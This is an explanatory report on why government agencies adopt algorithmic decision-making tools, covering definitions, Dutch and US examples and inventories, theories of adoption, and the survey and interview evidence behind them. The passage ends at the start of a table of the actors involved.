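# Why public agencies adopt algorithmic decision-making, and how their goals conflict

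## What algorithmic decision-making in government is

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make or advise on a decision about a person, firm or case. Government agencies use it mostly for routine decisions that they make in very large numbers, such as whether a family gets a benefit and how much, which tax returns to audit, and which building to inspect next. The practice predates the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, trace the ambition behind it at least to the Second World War and to operations research, which sought neutral, scientific methods for choosing the best course of action. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that began in 1948 by doing research for the US Air Force, later brought those methods to city government.

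Levy and colleagues call a technology algorithmic if it uses machine learning or explicitly programmed rules to "inform or execute government actions". This includes simple rules and tools that only give advice. Not everyone defines it this way. In 2018 New York City convened a task force to recommend how the city should govern automated decision systems, but its members spent their first months unable to agree on what one was, including whether an Excel spreadsheet qualified. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) point out in *Netherlands*, a country report on automated administrative decisions, that Dutch law has no single definition either, although many Dutch policy documents offer one. The definition matters because a law on automated decisions applies only to tools that fit it.

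### One benefit claim, four kinds of tool

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. She earns €1,400 a month and pays €900 in rent. (The claimant, the scheme and all the figures in this example are invented.)

The simplest tool is a fixed-rule calculator. For example, a rent subsidy might pay 80% of a claimant's rent, less 30% of any income above €1,000, and a programmer writes that rule into software. For a claimant with a rent of €900 and an income of €1,400, the software subtracts €120 from €720 and awards €600. Anyone who has the rule can check the result by hand. Mistakes come from bad data or from a programmer who misread the law, and a misreading affects every claimant in the same position.

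A statistical risk score estimates the chance that her claim contains an error, using past claims that staff have already checked. It does not decide her entitlement. Analysts pick a few features and fit a weight to each. Suppose the score z starts at −4, irregular earnings add 1.2, and a change of address in the past year adds 0.8. Both apply to her, so z is −2, and the standard formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that into a probability of about 0.12. The agency sends every claim above 0.10 to an investigator, including hers. Yet if the score is accurate, about 88 of every 100 claims like hers contain no error. Each of those 88 is a false positive, meaning a case wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant marked as a suspected fraudster. Somebody at the agency chose the 0.10 threshold, which the statistics do not determine.

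A machine-learning model can make the same prediction with far less guidance from the analyst. Levy and colleagues note that machine learning involves two algorithms, a training procedure that finds patterns in past cases and the resulting model, which scores new ones. The model might combine two hundred features in ways that nobody specified, give our claimant a score of 0.07 and not flag her. It may well be more accurate than the short list of weights, but no one can find the reason for its score just by reading through the model. The two kinds of tool overlap, since machine learning is itself a set of statistical techniques for fitting models to data.

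Someone has to decide what an algorithm should predict. In Santa Clara County, California, the Silicon Valley Triage Tool predicts which homeless people will become heavy users of costly public services in the next year, so that the county can house them first. Levy and colleagues observe that choosing this target is an ethical decision. People who cost more may also need more help, but a young person who costs little today and may suffer for decades could rank low on the list.

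The fourth tool is a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Given the tenancy agreement, the payslips and the caseworker's notes, it drafts the decision letter, stating the award of €600 and the reasons for it. A caseworker can read the draft, unlike two hundred interacting features, but a draft that overlooks a payslip or cites a rule that does not exist may be just as fluent as a correct one. An agency can also combine the tools, using the calculator to work out the sum, the risk score to pick the claims to check and the language model to write the letter.

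### How much the computer decides

The degree of automation can vary regardless of the technique used. A tool may only advise an official, who weighs its output along with other information. It may propose a decision that takes effect once an official approves it. Or it may issue the decision with no human involved, and an official reviews the file only if the person affected objects.

Three Dutch examples suggest that a high degree of automation does not require a sophisticated technique, since all three run on fixed rules but differ in how much they leave to people. The health inspectorate has an advisory decision tree that helps it prioritise new healthcare providers, according to the Algorithm Register (2026), the Dutch government's public list of the tools its agencies use. In the early 1980s, a grants officer had to sign off on student grants by accepting or rejecting the decision the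 computer proposed, as *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes. Since 1990, a central collection agency has turned speed-camera data into fines and posted them to drivers without human intervention.

The middle category has unclear boundaries. The grants officers were formally responsible for each assessment, but Bovens and Zouridis report that in practice they just pressed a button. Advice can also become a decision in practice. If investigators open only the claims that a risk score has flagged, the score in effect determines who is not investigated.

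Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for algorithmic decision-making in government. Hedström reviewed studies from 2016 to 2025 of automated decisions in citizen services (*Transforming Government: People, Process and Policy*, 2026) and found considerable conceptual ambiguity. In those studies, algorithms supported human decision-makers in seven different roles, with varying degrees of automation. Hedström takes this as evidence against simply dividing decisions into automated and human ones. Hedström also found that researchers have focused on administrative efficiency and written much less about what citizens experience.

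### From street level to system level

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes within the rules. Much of it has traditionally belonged to frontline workers who deal with individual cases, such as welfare caseworkers, tax inspectors and police officers. Researchers call them street-level bureaucrats. The term comes from Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that their routines and everyday choices effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

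Bovens and Zouridis describe what happened to this discretion in two Dutch bureaucracies. In the old student grants department, officers often knew the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. If a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, the officer estimated their income. This allowed officers to be kind, but also to be arbitrary. Women could receive less than men because they could supposedly sew their own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study.

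Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. They then took over more of the officers' work, in steps that Bovens and Zouridis describe. A printed template for decisions requires fixed categories of decision, which allow a standard assessment. Once the assessment is standard, the agency knows exactly which facts it needs and can standardise the form as well. A new statute in 1986 laid down the whole assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the allocating officers. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks began to disappear too. The organisation turned to building systems and linking them to those of other agencies, becoming a system-level bureaucracy.

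Speeding fines changed in the same way, but more quickly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. The system that replaced this sets a fixed fine for a given excess speed, whatever the circumstances.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
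| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion of officials who apply the law | Ample | Little | None |

The last row is easy to misread, because Bovens and Zouridis think discretion passes to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into software, rather than vanishing. These people decide which definition of income to use, what a vague term means and which databases to connect, and their decisions then apply to every case. The student grants software, for example, applied a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court rejected. Bovens and Zouridis accept that such systems remove the personal bias of the official who handles the file, but they worry about who checks the designers.

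They also limit the claim to large "decision factories" that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will follow. Law with an if/then structure is easy to program, unlike law that lists interests for an official to weigh. Size and centralisation make the move more likely, but even a large agency will make it only if legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition and efficiency-minded managers back them.

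Later research has confirmed this account only in part, as Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) concede in *Automated Discretion*. Inspectors with new enforcement software found ways to protect their room for judgement, and one pair of case studies concluded that discretion was hidden at the operational level rather than moved elsewhere. Where the law is complex, staff can still influence a result through the data they enter. Meanwhile, the decision factories automated further. In 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications, while civil servants handled those with a possible fraud risk or with foreign aspects and too little data. Zouridis and colleagues also describe a new group with ample discretion, the data professionals whose analyses determine which kinds of case count as risky.

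### Adoption, and the reform ideas behind it

Adoption is an agency's decision to take up a tool, implementation is putting the tool into service, and diffusion is its spread into routine use. An agency might buy a risk score, connect it to the case files, and discover two years later that half its caseworkers ignore it. That agency has adopted and implemented the tool, but diffusion has stalled. The distinction is useful because the reasons agencies buy such tools may not explain why staff use them, although Levy and colleagues caution that real projects rarely move through neat stages.

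A driver is anything that makes an agency more likely to adopt a tool, whether or not officials give it as their reason. A shrinking budget may be a driver, as may a visit from a vendor, a private company that sells the tool or runs it for the agency. Institutional pressure is a more social driver. It is pressure on an agency to conform, and it comes from those with power over the agency, from its peers or from its professions.

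Studies of adoption tend to take three sets of reform ideas for granted. New public management, a term Christopher Hood popularized in 1991, covers the effort to run government more like a business, with performance targets, contracting out and close attention to cost. On this view, an algorithm is attractive because it lets each official handle more cases. Patrick Dunleavy, Helen Margetts and colleagues proposed digital-era governance in the mid-2000s, partly in reaction. They argued that the earlier reforms had broken government into too many separate units, and that digital technology could help join services up again around the citizen. Dutch child benefit fits this idea rather well, since the benefits agency's computer prepares an application when a birth is registered, and the parents only have to check it. Public value management, which draws on Mark Moore's work from the 1990s, starts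 from public value, meaning what a public body should produce for society, including fairness and lawfulness as well as output. Managers have to find out what citizens and their representatives want, and efficiency is only part of that. The same risk score can therefore succeed by the standards of new public management and fail by those of public value management. Two goals are in tension when pursuing one makes the other harder to reach.

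### How much of it there is

In the United States, federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. For 2025, 56 agencies submitted returns, listing 3,611 uses in total. That is 69% more than the 2,133 uses recorded by 23 January 2025 in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also gives a 69% rise. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a rise of 105% because it uses a provisional 2024 total of 1,757. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) gives a total of "over 1700" as of 16 December 2024, the day submissions were due. Brookings counts 41 agencies with documented uses in 2025; the other 15 may have submitted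 returns with no uses to list.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases. This looks too high, because AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot, or 1,480 in total. The difference of 338 equals the number of entries with no stage listed. Another 1,479 were still in development or acquisition, and agencies had retired the remaining 314.

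Some of the growth is real, and some comes from more complete reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had begun including research and development uses it previously left out. Without NASA in either year's count, the rise is about 51%.

The list also leaves out many uses of algorithms. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. It also lets agencies report twenty common office uses collectively, such as writing first drafts of documents, unless a use is high-impact. A caseworker's use of a general chatbot to draft letters may therefore not be listed separately. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that over three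 quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Because the inventory covers only AI, it may also omit a calculator that applies fixed rules, even if it decides a large number of claims.

Conversely, many of the uses on the list don't involve decisions about people. Science is the largest category in AI Analytics' tally, with 758 uses, followed by administration and IT. Benefits processing has 56, though agencies left the category blank for hundreds of entries.

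The 445 uses that agencies rated high-impact are closer to algorithmic decision-making, but that count depends on how much the AI must contribute to a decision. A use qualifies only if the AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas the 2024 rules also covered tools that "significantly influence" one. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label between the two years, and for more than half, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis. Some of them help to triage threats at FBI field offices. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether a tool is part of the decision-making process at all.

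The Dutch Algorithm Register, unlike the American list, includes simple rule-based tools, such as the health inspectorate's decision tree. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 published descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. It classed 41 of the algorithms as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful" algorithms. The register had only 675 entries at the start of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to the lower house of parliament. In the letter, the junior minister also declined, for the time being, to make registration a legal duty. Part of the increase comes from agencies working through a backlog. The tax authority had identified 84 algorithms in its second-highest category and published 35 entries, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer.

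Neither country's list weights its entries by the number of people they affect. Zouridis and colleagues estimate that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million Dutch income tax returns each year. A register could record the system behind these roughly ten million decisions in a single line.

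## Why agencies adopt: the main explanations and the evidence for them

The American and Dutch inventories record which tools agencies use, but not why they adopted them. Researchers give three main explanations: that agencies choose whatever best serves their goals, that they conform to outside pressure to look legitimate, and that adoption depends on the technology, the organisation and its environment together. The explanations overlap, and most of the evidence comes from asking officials what they think.

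### What each explanation predicts

Imagine two benefits agencies in neighbouring regions. The first has 40,000 unchecked claims and too few investigators, while the second has almost no backlog. A vendor offers both of them a risk score that picks out claims likely to contain errors. (The agencies and the figure are invented.)

One explanation is that agencies choose what best serves their goals. Officials compare an algorithmic tool, such as a risk score, with alternatives such as hiring more investigators, and adopt it if it does the job better or more cheaply. If this explanation is right, we would also expect them to drop tools that turn out not to work. The goal need not be to save money: senior managers at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, interviewed for *Exploring Public Sector Managers’ Motivations in Deploying Decision Support Tools*, wanted two such tools to support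 frontline workers' discretion.

Under the institutional explanation, the second agency also has a reason to buy. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field grow alike because they all seek legitimacy, meaning acceptance by those whose support they need. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an agency depends on, such as the ministry that funds it, and less formally from the public. Mimetic pressure leads an agency that is unsure what to do to copy peers that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as managers and IT specialists pick up the same ideas of good practice from conferences, associations and job changes. The second agency might therefore buy the risk score because the minister wants digital government, or because a neighbouring agency has just won praise for using it. If this explanation is right, mandates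 and adoption by neighbouring agencies should predict whether an agency adopts better than the size of its backlog does.

DiMaggio and Powell expected early adopters of an innovation to act mostly on a need. Once the innovation has spread and people think they know what it is good for, they expected later adopters to act more out of concern for how they look. Evidence about early adopters is therefore not enough to explain why later ones adopt.

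The technology–organisation–environment (TOE) framework, from a 1990 book by Louis Tornatzky and Mitchell Fleischer, groups the influences on adoption under three headings. Technology covers whether the tool improves on what the agency already has and fits its systems. Organisation covers the agency's staff, money, data, leadership and culture. Environment covers the law, politicians, citizens and other agencies. In our example, even the first agency might not adopt the risk score if its old case files are on paper or none of its staff can maintain a statistical model.

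TOE does not specify which factors matter, so each researcher has to choose them. This makes the framework easy to apply but hard to refute. It can also include the factors that rival explanations emphasize, since a tool's usefulness counts as technology and pressure from a ministry counts as environment. TOE works better as a checklist than as a theory, but it includes a claim the other explanations tend to neglect, that an agency can have good reasons to adopt a tool and still be unable to.

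Jane Fountain's technology enactment framework, from 2001, complicates these explanations. It distinguishes the objective technology, meaning the hardware and software, from the enacted technology, meaning the technology as officials perceive, design, implement and use it. Rules, hierarchies and habits shape the enacted technology, so our two agencies could buy identical software and use it differently. Investigators at one might open a file because its score is high, while the other agency might only list the scores in a monthly report.

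### A long list of factors, few of them tested

In *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration*, Madan and Ashok (2023) used the technology-organization-environment (TOE) framework to sort earlier research on the subject. They searched three databases for work published after 2010 and kept 73 publications on machine learning or natural language processing in public administration, excluding policing, healthcare, universities and smart cities. They found the following adoption factors.

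| Context | Factor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | IT assets | Good data, computing power, systems that can be connected |
| | IT capabilities | Staff who understand data, access to outside specialists |
| | Perceived benefits | Lower costs, new solutions, meeting users' needs |
| Organisation | Culture | Willingness to experiment and take risks |
| | Leadership | Managers who back change, a technically able head of IT |
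| | Inertia | Centralised decisions, scarce money, resistance to sharing data |
| Environment | Vertical pressures | Elections, mandates, regulation, procurement rules |
| | Horizontal pressures | Rival agencies, citizens' demands, industry, the media |
| All three | Absorptive capacity | Ability to take in new knowledge, built up in earlier digital projects |

The list records what researchers discuss, which may differ from what matters most to agencies. Madan and Ashok cite 23 works for IT assets and only four for perceived benefits, but this doesn't mean that IT assets matter six times as much. Absorptive capacity is the least obvious factor on the list. An agency that has already run digital projects has the systems, contacts and experience to judge a new tool. It may also have a clearer idea of what it wants, which makes it less likely to copy other agencies.

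Few of the publications could test any of this. Of the 73, seven were quantitative, 21 were qualitative, three used mixed methods, and 42 were conceptual papers or literature reviews. The surveys and case comparisons below provide some of the missing evidence.

### Usefulness and public demand

The broadest test so far is a survey of 576 public managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi conducted it in March 2024 for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and reported the results in *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (2024). About 52% of the managers said their organisation had at least one AI project in use, 34% said it had none, and the rest did not know or did not answer.

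Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi then asked the managers how far they agreed that their organisation had "extensively adopted AI" in service delivery, internal operations and policy decisions. They used a regression to estimate how closely each of 14 possible drivers was linked to adoption, holding the others constant. Six had a statistically significant link: perceived benefits, in-house expertise, a strong AI strategy, a culture open to innovation, support from leaders, and a belief that citizens want AI-powered services.

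The results for perceived benefits and citizens' wishes roughly fit the goal-based explanation. The managers expected AI mainly to make their organisations more efficient and secondly to make data more accurate. Two drivers that the institutional explanation would favour, competition with similar organisations and incentives from the national government, showed no significant link. The budget showed none either, which is surprising given how often officials mention money. This may be because a tight budget both encourages an agency to automate and prevents it from paying for the software, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

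Governments and peers may still matter. Suppose a national incentive scheme leads an agency to write an AI strategy, and the strategy leads to projects. In a regression that includes both, the incentive's effect will tend to be attributed to the strategy, because the incentive adds little predictive power once the strategy is known. The causation could also run backwards. An agency that has used AI for three years has probably hired experts and written a strategy, and its managers have had time to convince themselves of the benefits.

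Interviews can at least show whether the problem or the technology came first. For *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations*, Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner interviewed 17 people working on AI projects in eight Swiss organisations between August 2020 and July 2021. The organisations ranged from a regional agency with just over 20 employees to state-owned enterprises with tens of thousands. In most of them, the problem came first. Staff were trying to schedule equipment or answer customers, found that conventional software could not do it, and turned to AI. An interviewee at a state-owned enterprise said that "we did not start with the intention of using AI".

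Some of the organisations instead hired specialists and prepared their data for AI before they had a particular use in mind. Another interviewee warned against using AI to solve "problems you first have to create". People who have spent two years on a project are likely to describe it as the answer to a real problem. Still, several interviewees said that AI had been an afterthought, which would be surprising if their organisations mainly wanted to be seen using it.

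### Pressure to conform

In *Making sense of AI benefits*, Madan and Ashok (2025) tested the institutional explanation directly in Canada. In spring 2022 they surveyed people, including some consultants, involved in digital projects in federal, provincial and municipal government, and received 272 usable responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about what drives new technology in their organisation and what AI would do for it. Madan and Ashok split coercive pressure into vertical pressure, from politicians and oversight bodies, and service pressure, from citizens. They also asked whether consultants drive adoption.

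They used a structural equation model to estimate all the relationships at once. The coefficients in the table are standardised, so the 0.21 in the first row means that when service pressure is one standard deviation higher, perceived benefits are on average 0.21 standard deviations higher, other things being equal.

| Pressure | What the statements were about | Link to perceived benefits of AI | Link from consultants to the pressure |
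|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Citizens' demands and expectations | 0.21* | 0.13* |
| Vertical | Political change, mandates, audits | 0.02 | 0.32* |
| Mimetic | Competition with peers, economic change, demographic change | 0.07 | 0.32* |
| Normative | Contact with other agencies, associations and firms | 0.06 | 0.29* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only service pressure had a significant link to perceived benefits. Madan and Ashok conclude that "demand pull" drives the early stages of AI adoption more than "technology push" does. Agencies look for ways to meet demands they are struggling with, and the availability of a new technology is not enough by itself to make them adopt it.

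This goes somewhat beyond the survey, which measured the perceived benefit of AI, not adoption. A manager can be sure that AI would speed up applications but work for an agency that never adopts it. The links are also weak. The whole model, including the organisation's size and whether it already used AI, explains about 19% of the variation in perceived benefits.

The survey is weak evidence that Canadian agencies don't copy each other, because only one of the three statements meant to measure mimetic pressure mentions peers. The other two are about whether economic and demographic changes drive new technology, on the theory that uncertainty makes organisations imitate one another. But an agency might well respond to an ageing population without copying anybody.

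Madan and Ashok class service pressure as coercive because an agency that disappoints the public loses legitimacy. But an agency that buys software because citizens want faster decisions is also trying to do its job. So the one significant result fits the goal-based explanation at least as well as the institutional one, and Madan and Ashok themselves take it as a sign that agencies still judge AI by whether it improves performance.

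They also interviewed 38 people, some of whom had answered the survey. The interviewees said no minister had told them to use machine learning. Politicians demanded efficiency, less red tape and evidence-based decisions, and left officials to work out how to deliver them. Some politicians avoided AI because it looked politically risky. There was some pressure to imitate others, as heads of IT competed to have the latest technology and one adviser complained of senior officials who read about AI in *Forbes* and decided they had to have it too. But the interviewees considered this pressure marginal, since hardly any peer had yet shown results worth copying.

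Madan and Ashok's account of how these influences combine is more persuasive than the coefficients. Politicians, peers, consultants and the media shape what officials associate with AI. Little happens until an event, such as a pandemic or a wave of retirements that leaves too few staff for the work, makes officials look for solutions. They then run a pilot and revise their opinion based on how it goes. On this account, the two explanations answer different questions, because need determines when an agency starts looking and institutional pressure influences which solutions it thinks of.

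In the survey, consultants are linked to all four pressures but have no significant direct link to perceived benefits. Madan and Ashok infer that consultants influence perceived benefits only through service pressure. By the model's figures, that indirect effect is very small (0.129 × 0.208, or less than 0.03). The survey also measures consultants' influence with a single statement, and an official who sees pressure everywhere might agree with that statement as well as those about the four pressures.

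Elsewhere, pressure from higher levels of government seems to matter more. Neumann and colleagues describe a 2021 study of German, Norwegian and Finnish municipalities in which government pressure, government incentives and regulatory support were among the most important influences on building AI capability. Public pressure and the perceived value of AI mattered less. These findings are nearly the opposite of the Canadian result, and the finding on incentives contradicts the seven-country survey. The studies measured different outcomes, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neumann and colleagues also cite a study in which pressure encouraged local governments in China to introduce chatbots, and Madan and Ashok cite research that attributes AI adoption there partly to political tournaments between local governments. Coercion and rivalry may be stronger where higher levels of government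 have more power over local officials' careers.

The reasons for adoption may also change over time. Madan and Ashok ran their survey several months before the release of ChatGPT, when few Canadian agencies routinely used AI. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) describes public organisations across Europe experimenting with generative AI under political pressure, amid a shared conviction that innovation must move fast. The paper itself examines how people justified one generative AI decision-support tool, and how such projects survive setbacks. If a project continues mainly because everyone believes in innovation, the institutional explanation fits it better than the goal-based one. DiMaggio and Powell would have expected a shift towards institutional reasons as the technology spread. But a 2022 Canadian survey and a 2026 study of one tool differ in too many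 ways to establish that shift. To do that, researchers would have to question the same agencies repeatedly.

Generative AI also challenges an assumption behind all these explanations, that the agency decides whether to adopt. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) studied both individual civil servants and their organisations in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*. The Joint Research Centre's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), which summarises their 31 interviews, reports that many civil servants already use such tools to draft emails, summarise reports and even flag compliance issues, while most administrations are still working out how to use the technology strategically and safely. In these cases, routine use has come before the organisation's decision, so an agency that formally adopts a chatbot may partly be approving what its staff already do.

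### Capacity, and what institutions do to a tool

Four of the six significant drivers in the seven-country survey are features of the organisation: expertise, strategy, culture and leadership. This supports the TOE argument that wanting a tool is not enough for an agency to adopt it. Size mattered less than one might expect, as around 60% of the managers who gave a number reported at least one AI project in use in every size group above 20 employees.

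Neumann and colleagues suggest that the capacities an organisation needs change as it gains experience. They sorted their eight Swiss organisations by maturity. Four were just starting, and three of these had introduced a chatbot. This group most needed a few motivated employees and an outside partner with the right skills. Two had moved on to more central tasks, where nearly everything mattered, including the budget, support from top management and efforts to win over staff. The two most experienced had roughly 50 and 100 AI projects. Money and staff were less of a problem for them, but friction had appeared between the units that built the tools and those meant to use them.

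Neumann and colleagues compared different organisations at one time rather than following any of them through the stages, so their comparison does not establish that a typical agency follows this path. The two most experienced organisations were both large state-owned enterprises that partly compete in a market. They may have needed different things because they were richer or more like companies, rather than because they had more practice with AI.

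Neumann and colleagues rated almost all the environmental factors as unimportant. The main exception was customers' readiness for AI, which mattered in the middle group. This may be partly because they chose organisations from one country to keep national policy as constant as possible. People who all work under the same laws may not think of those laws as a reason their project succeeded. The interviewees did complain about data protection, unclear regulations, rigid public budgets and the difficulty of recruiting. The finding that the environment matters little depends on whether a rigid budget is classed as part of the organisation or part of its environment, which is largely a matter of convention.

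These complaints also support Fountain's point. A team in a Swiss ministry wanted to develop its tool through short cycles of trial and error, but was told that the federal government did not work that way. In Canada, Madan and Ashok heard that funding bodies require projects to calculate their return on investment before they begin, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what the model can do. Procurement rules favour established suppliers, and central IT departments decide where software may run. One data scientist said colleagues had written code that was never used because the IT department could not understand it or found it insecure.

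The survey results are consistent with this. Organisations that had AI in use rated its benefits higher than those without any, but organisations that were only piloting it did not. One interviewee described most government projects as boutique experiments that are celebrated and then disappear. Madan and Ashok expect that AI in Canadian government will mostly extend existing processes, because that is what the rules on money, procurement and IT allow. This illustrates technology enactment, in which an agency may set out to acquire a tool that transforms its work but end up with one that fits its existing way of working.

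Strictly speaking, TOE can account for all of these examples as inertia. None of these studies followed the same software into several agencies and compared what happened to it in each, which would be needed to show that institutions reshape a tool as well as delay or block it.

### An attempt to put the drivers in order

In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic decisions in fraud detection*, Tan, Petit Jean and colleagues tried to work out where an agency should begin when many factors affect adoption and one another. They studied Belgian tax and social security. Their subject is closer to algorithmic decision-making than most of this research, since a fraud model helps decide whom an agency investigates. Between October 2020 and June 2021 they conducted 66 interviews with officials and other experts, identified 13 drivers of adoption, and ordered them using interpretive structural modelling.

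The technique builds a hierarchy of drivers by comparing them in pairs. For each pair, the researchers decide whether one driver influences the other, both influence each other, or neither does. The 13 drivers form 78 pairs. Eight researchers assessed these separately, using what the interviewees had said, and then agreed on a joint answer.

To illustrate the next steps with three drivers and invented judgements, suppose trust influences interoperability (how easily organisations can exchange data), and interoperability influences perceived usefulness. The researchers infer that trust also influences usefulness, through interoperability. They then place at the top any driver that influences no others, except ones that influence it in return. Usefulness influences neither of the other two, so it goes at the top. With usefulness removed, interoperability influences nothing that is left, so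 it goes on the next level down. Trust goes at the bottom because the other two depend on it.

Applied to all 13 drivers, the technique produced five layers. From the bottom up, they are:

1. trust in the administration, the technology and its providers, including officials' beliefs about whether citizens trust them;
2. interoperability;
3. perceived usefulness;
4. data governance, which combines governance systems, technical infrastructure, management systems and social and cultural conditions;
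5. digital governance, which combines regulation, policy priorities, public values, perceived risks, skills and the maturity of the technology.

Tan and colleagues advise policymakers to work up from the bottom of the hierarchy. Before an agency drafts rules for a fraud model, it should find out whether people trust the agency with their data and whether the databases can be connected. Perceived usefulness is in the middle of the hierarchy. If it depends on whether officials trust a tool and can get the data, then the goal-based explanation starts from something that other drivers partly produce. Madan and Ashok also treat perceived benefits as something to explain, while Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi treat them as a cause of adoption. Perceived benefits could be both.

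A single different judgment can erase the order. In the three-driver example, the researchers could plausibly have decided that usefulness also influences trust, since people may come to trust a tool because it works. Each driver would then influence the other two, directly or through the chain, and the three layers would become one.

A second calculation by Tan and colleagues adds to the doubt. They counted how many drivers each one influences and how many influence it, and all 13 scored high on both counts. They take this as a sign of how complex and interdependent the drivers are, but it is hard to reconcile with the layers. If one traces every chain of influence to its end, no other driver can influence one that is alone at the bottom. Yet by their count at least six others influence trust. The safest reading is that the Belgian experts saw all the drivers as connected, with trust as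 a sensible place to start. The interviews do not show that trust comes first in causing adoption, and Tan and colleagues suggest that others use the model as a basis for testing causes statistically.

### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all of this research relies on self-report. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi acknowledge that managers may not know everything their organisation uses, so they let them answer for their own team or department. They recruited through a commercial survey panel and do not claim that the sample is representative. In both surveys, the same person rated the supposed causes and the outcome. Someone enthusiastic about AI may report strong leadership, eager citizens and extensive adoption, which would make the three correlated even if none causes another. Records of contracts or of tools in service would measure adoption more reliably, but none of these studies used them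 as its outcome.

Survivor bias affects the case studies in particular. Neumann and colleagues included only organisations that were working on at least one AI project. Maragno, Tangi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the factors, affordances and constraints outlining the implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, started from a catalogue of 686 European projects and considered only those that had reached at least a pilot, had a clear description and had someone to contact. They ended up with eight organisations, in which they found technological, organisational and environmental factors closely intertwined. This is a reasonable way to study how implementation works, but it cannot show how adopters differ from non-adopters. Even if all eight organisations had supportive leaders, for example, agencies that decided against AI might have had them too.

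Cases in which an agency considered a tool and rejected it would be especially useful for judging the goal-based explanation, but catalogues of AI projects leave them out. For example, an agency that examined a risk score, decided it was not worth the money and hired two investigators instead would be good evidence that agencies choose on the merits. The Canadian and seven-country surveys do better because they include organisations without AI, although neither separates those that rejected a tool from those that never considered one.

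The research is also mostly about AI in general. Half of the Swiss organisations were using chatbots, which answer questions and do not usually decide cases. Most of the definitions exclude fixed-rule systems, such as the one that issues Dutch speeding fines, even though these systems make very many decisions. An agency may have quite different reasons for automating a clear legal rule than for buying a model that predicts fraud.

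Few studies can separate cause from correlation. *AI adoption in public administration* used an experimental design to examine whether public managers were willing to implement AI for various internal management purposes and whether other employees were willing to accept it. Both groups were mostly sceptical. Unlike an ordinary survey, an experiment can vary one feature of a proposal at a time and isolate its effect on people's answers. But managers who say in a study that they would implement AI may not go on to buy it, and findings about managing staff may not apply to decisions about citizens' benefits. A more direct test would follow similar agencies before and after a mandate or a grant reached only some of them, and check which ones then bought a tool and which were still using it a few years later.

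## Who shapes the decision to adopt

The adoption surveys asked one person to answer for a whole organisation, but people in the same agency often disagree about a tool, and people outside the agency also have influence. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people at three US public agencies for *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), asking how their agencies decide whether to build or buy AI tools, mainly for social services. Six were agency leaders, six developed or analysed AI tools, two managed frontline staff and two were frontline workers. They described disagreements at every level, including among directors.

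### A map of the actors

An actor's influence depends partly on when they can exert it. Someone has to frame the problem, design the tool, buy it (unless the agency builds its own) and use it, and someone may later contest the results. The order of these steps varies. If a vendor sells a finished product, most of the design is done before the agency signs a contract.

Influence also comes in different forms. *Exploring How The Use Of Business Intelligence (BI) Impacts Organisational Power Dynamics* (Mahroof, Sivarajah and colleagues, 2019) uses a distinction that Cynthia Hardy drew in 1996. Resource power comes from having something that others need, such as money, information or expertise. Process power is control over the procedure a group uses to make decisions. Meaning power is the ability to shape what people take for granted, so that conflict never arises. For example, if everyone at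 a benefits agency thinks of its backlog as a fraud problem, nobody will propose hiring more staff to answer the phones.

The table simplifies, particularly about motives, which differ within each group.

| Actor | What they tend to want | Main sources of power | Stages where they have most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians, budget offices | Visible results within a budget | Money, legislation, approval of contracts | Framing, buying |
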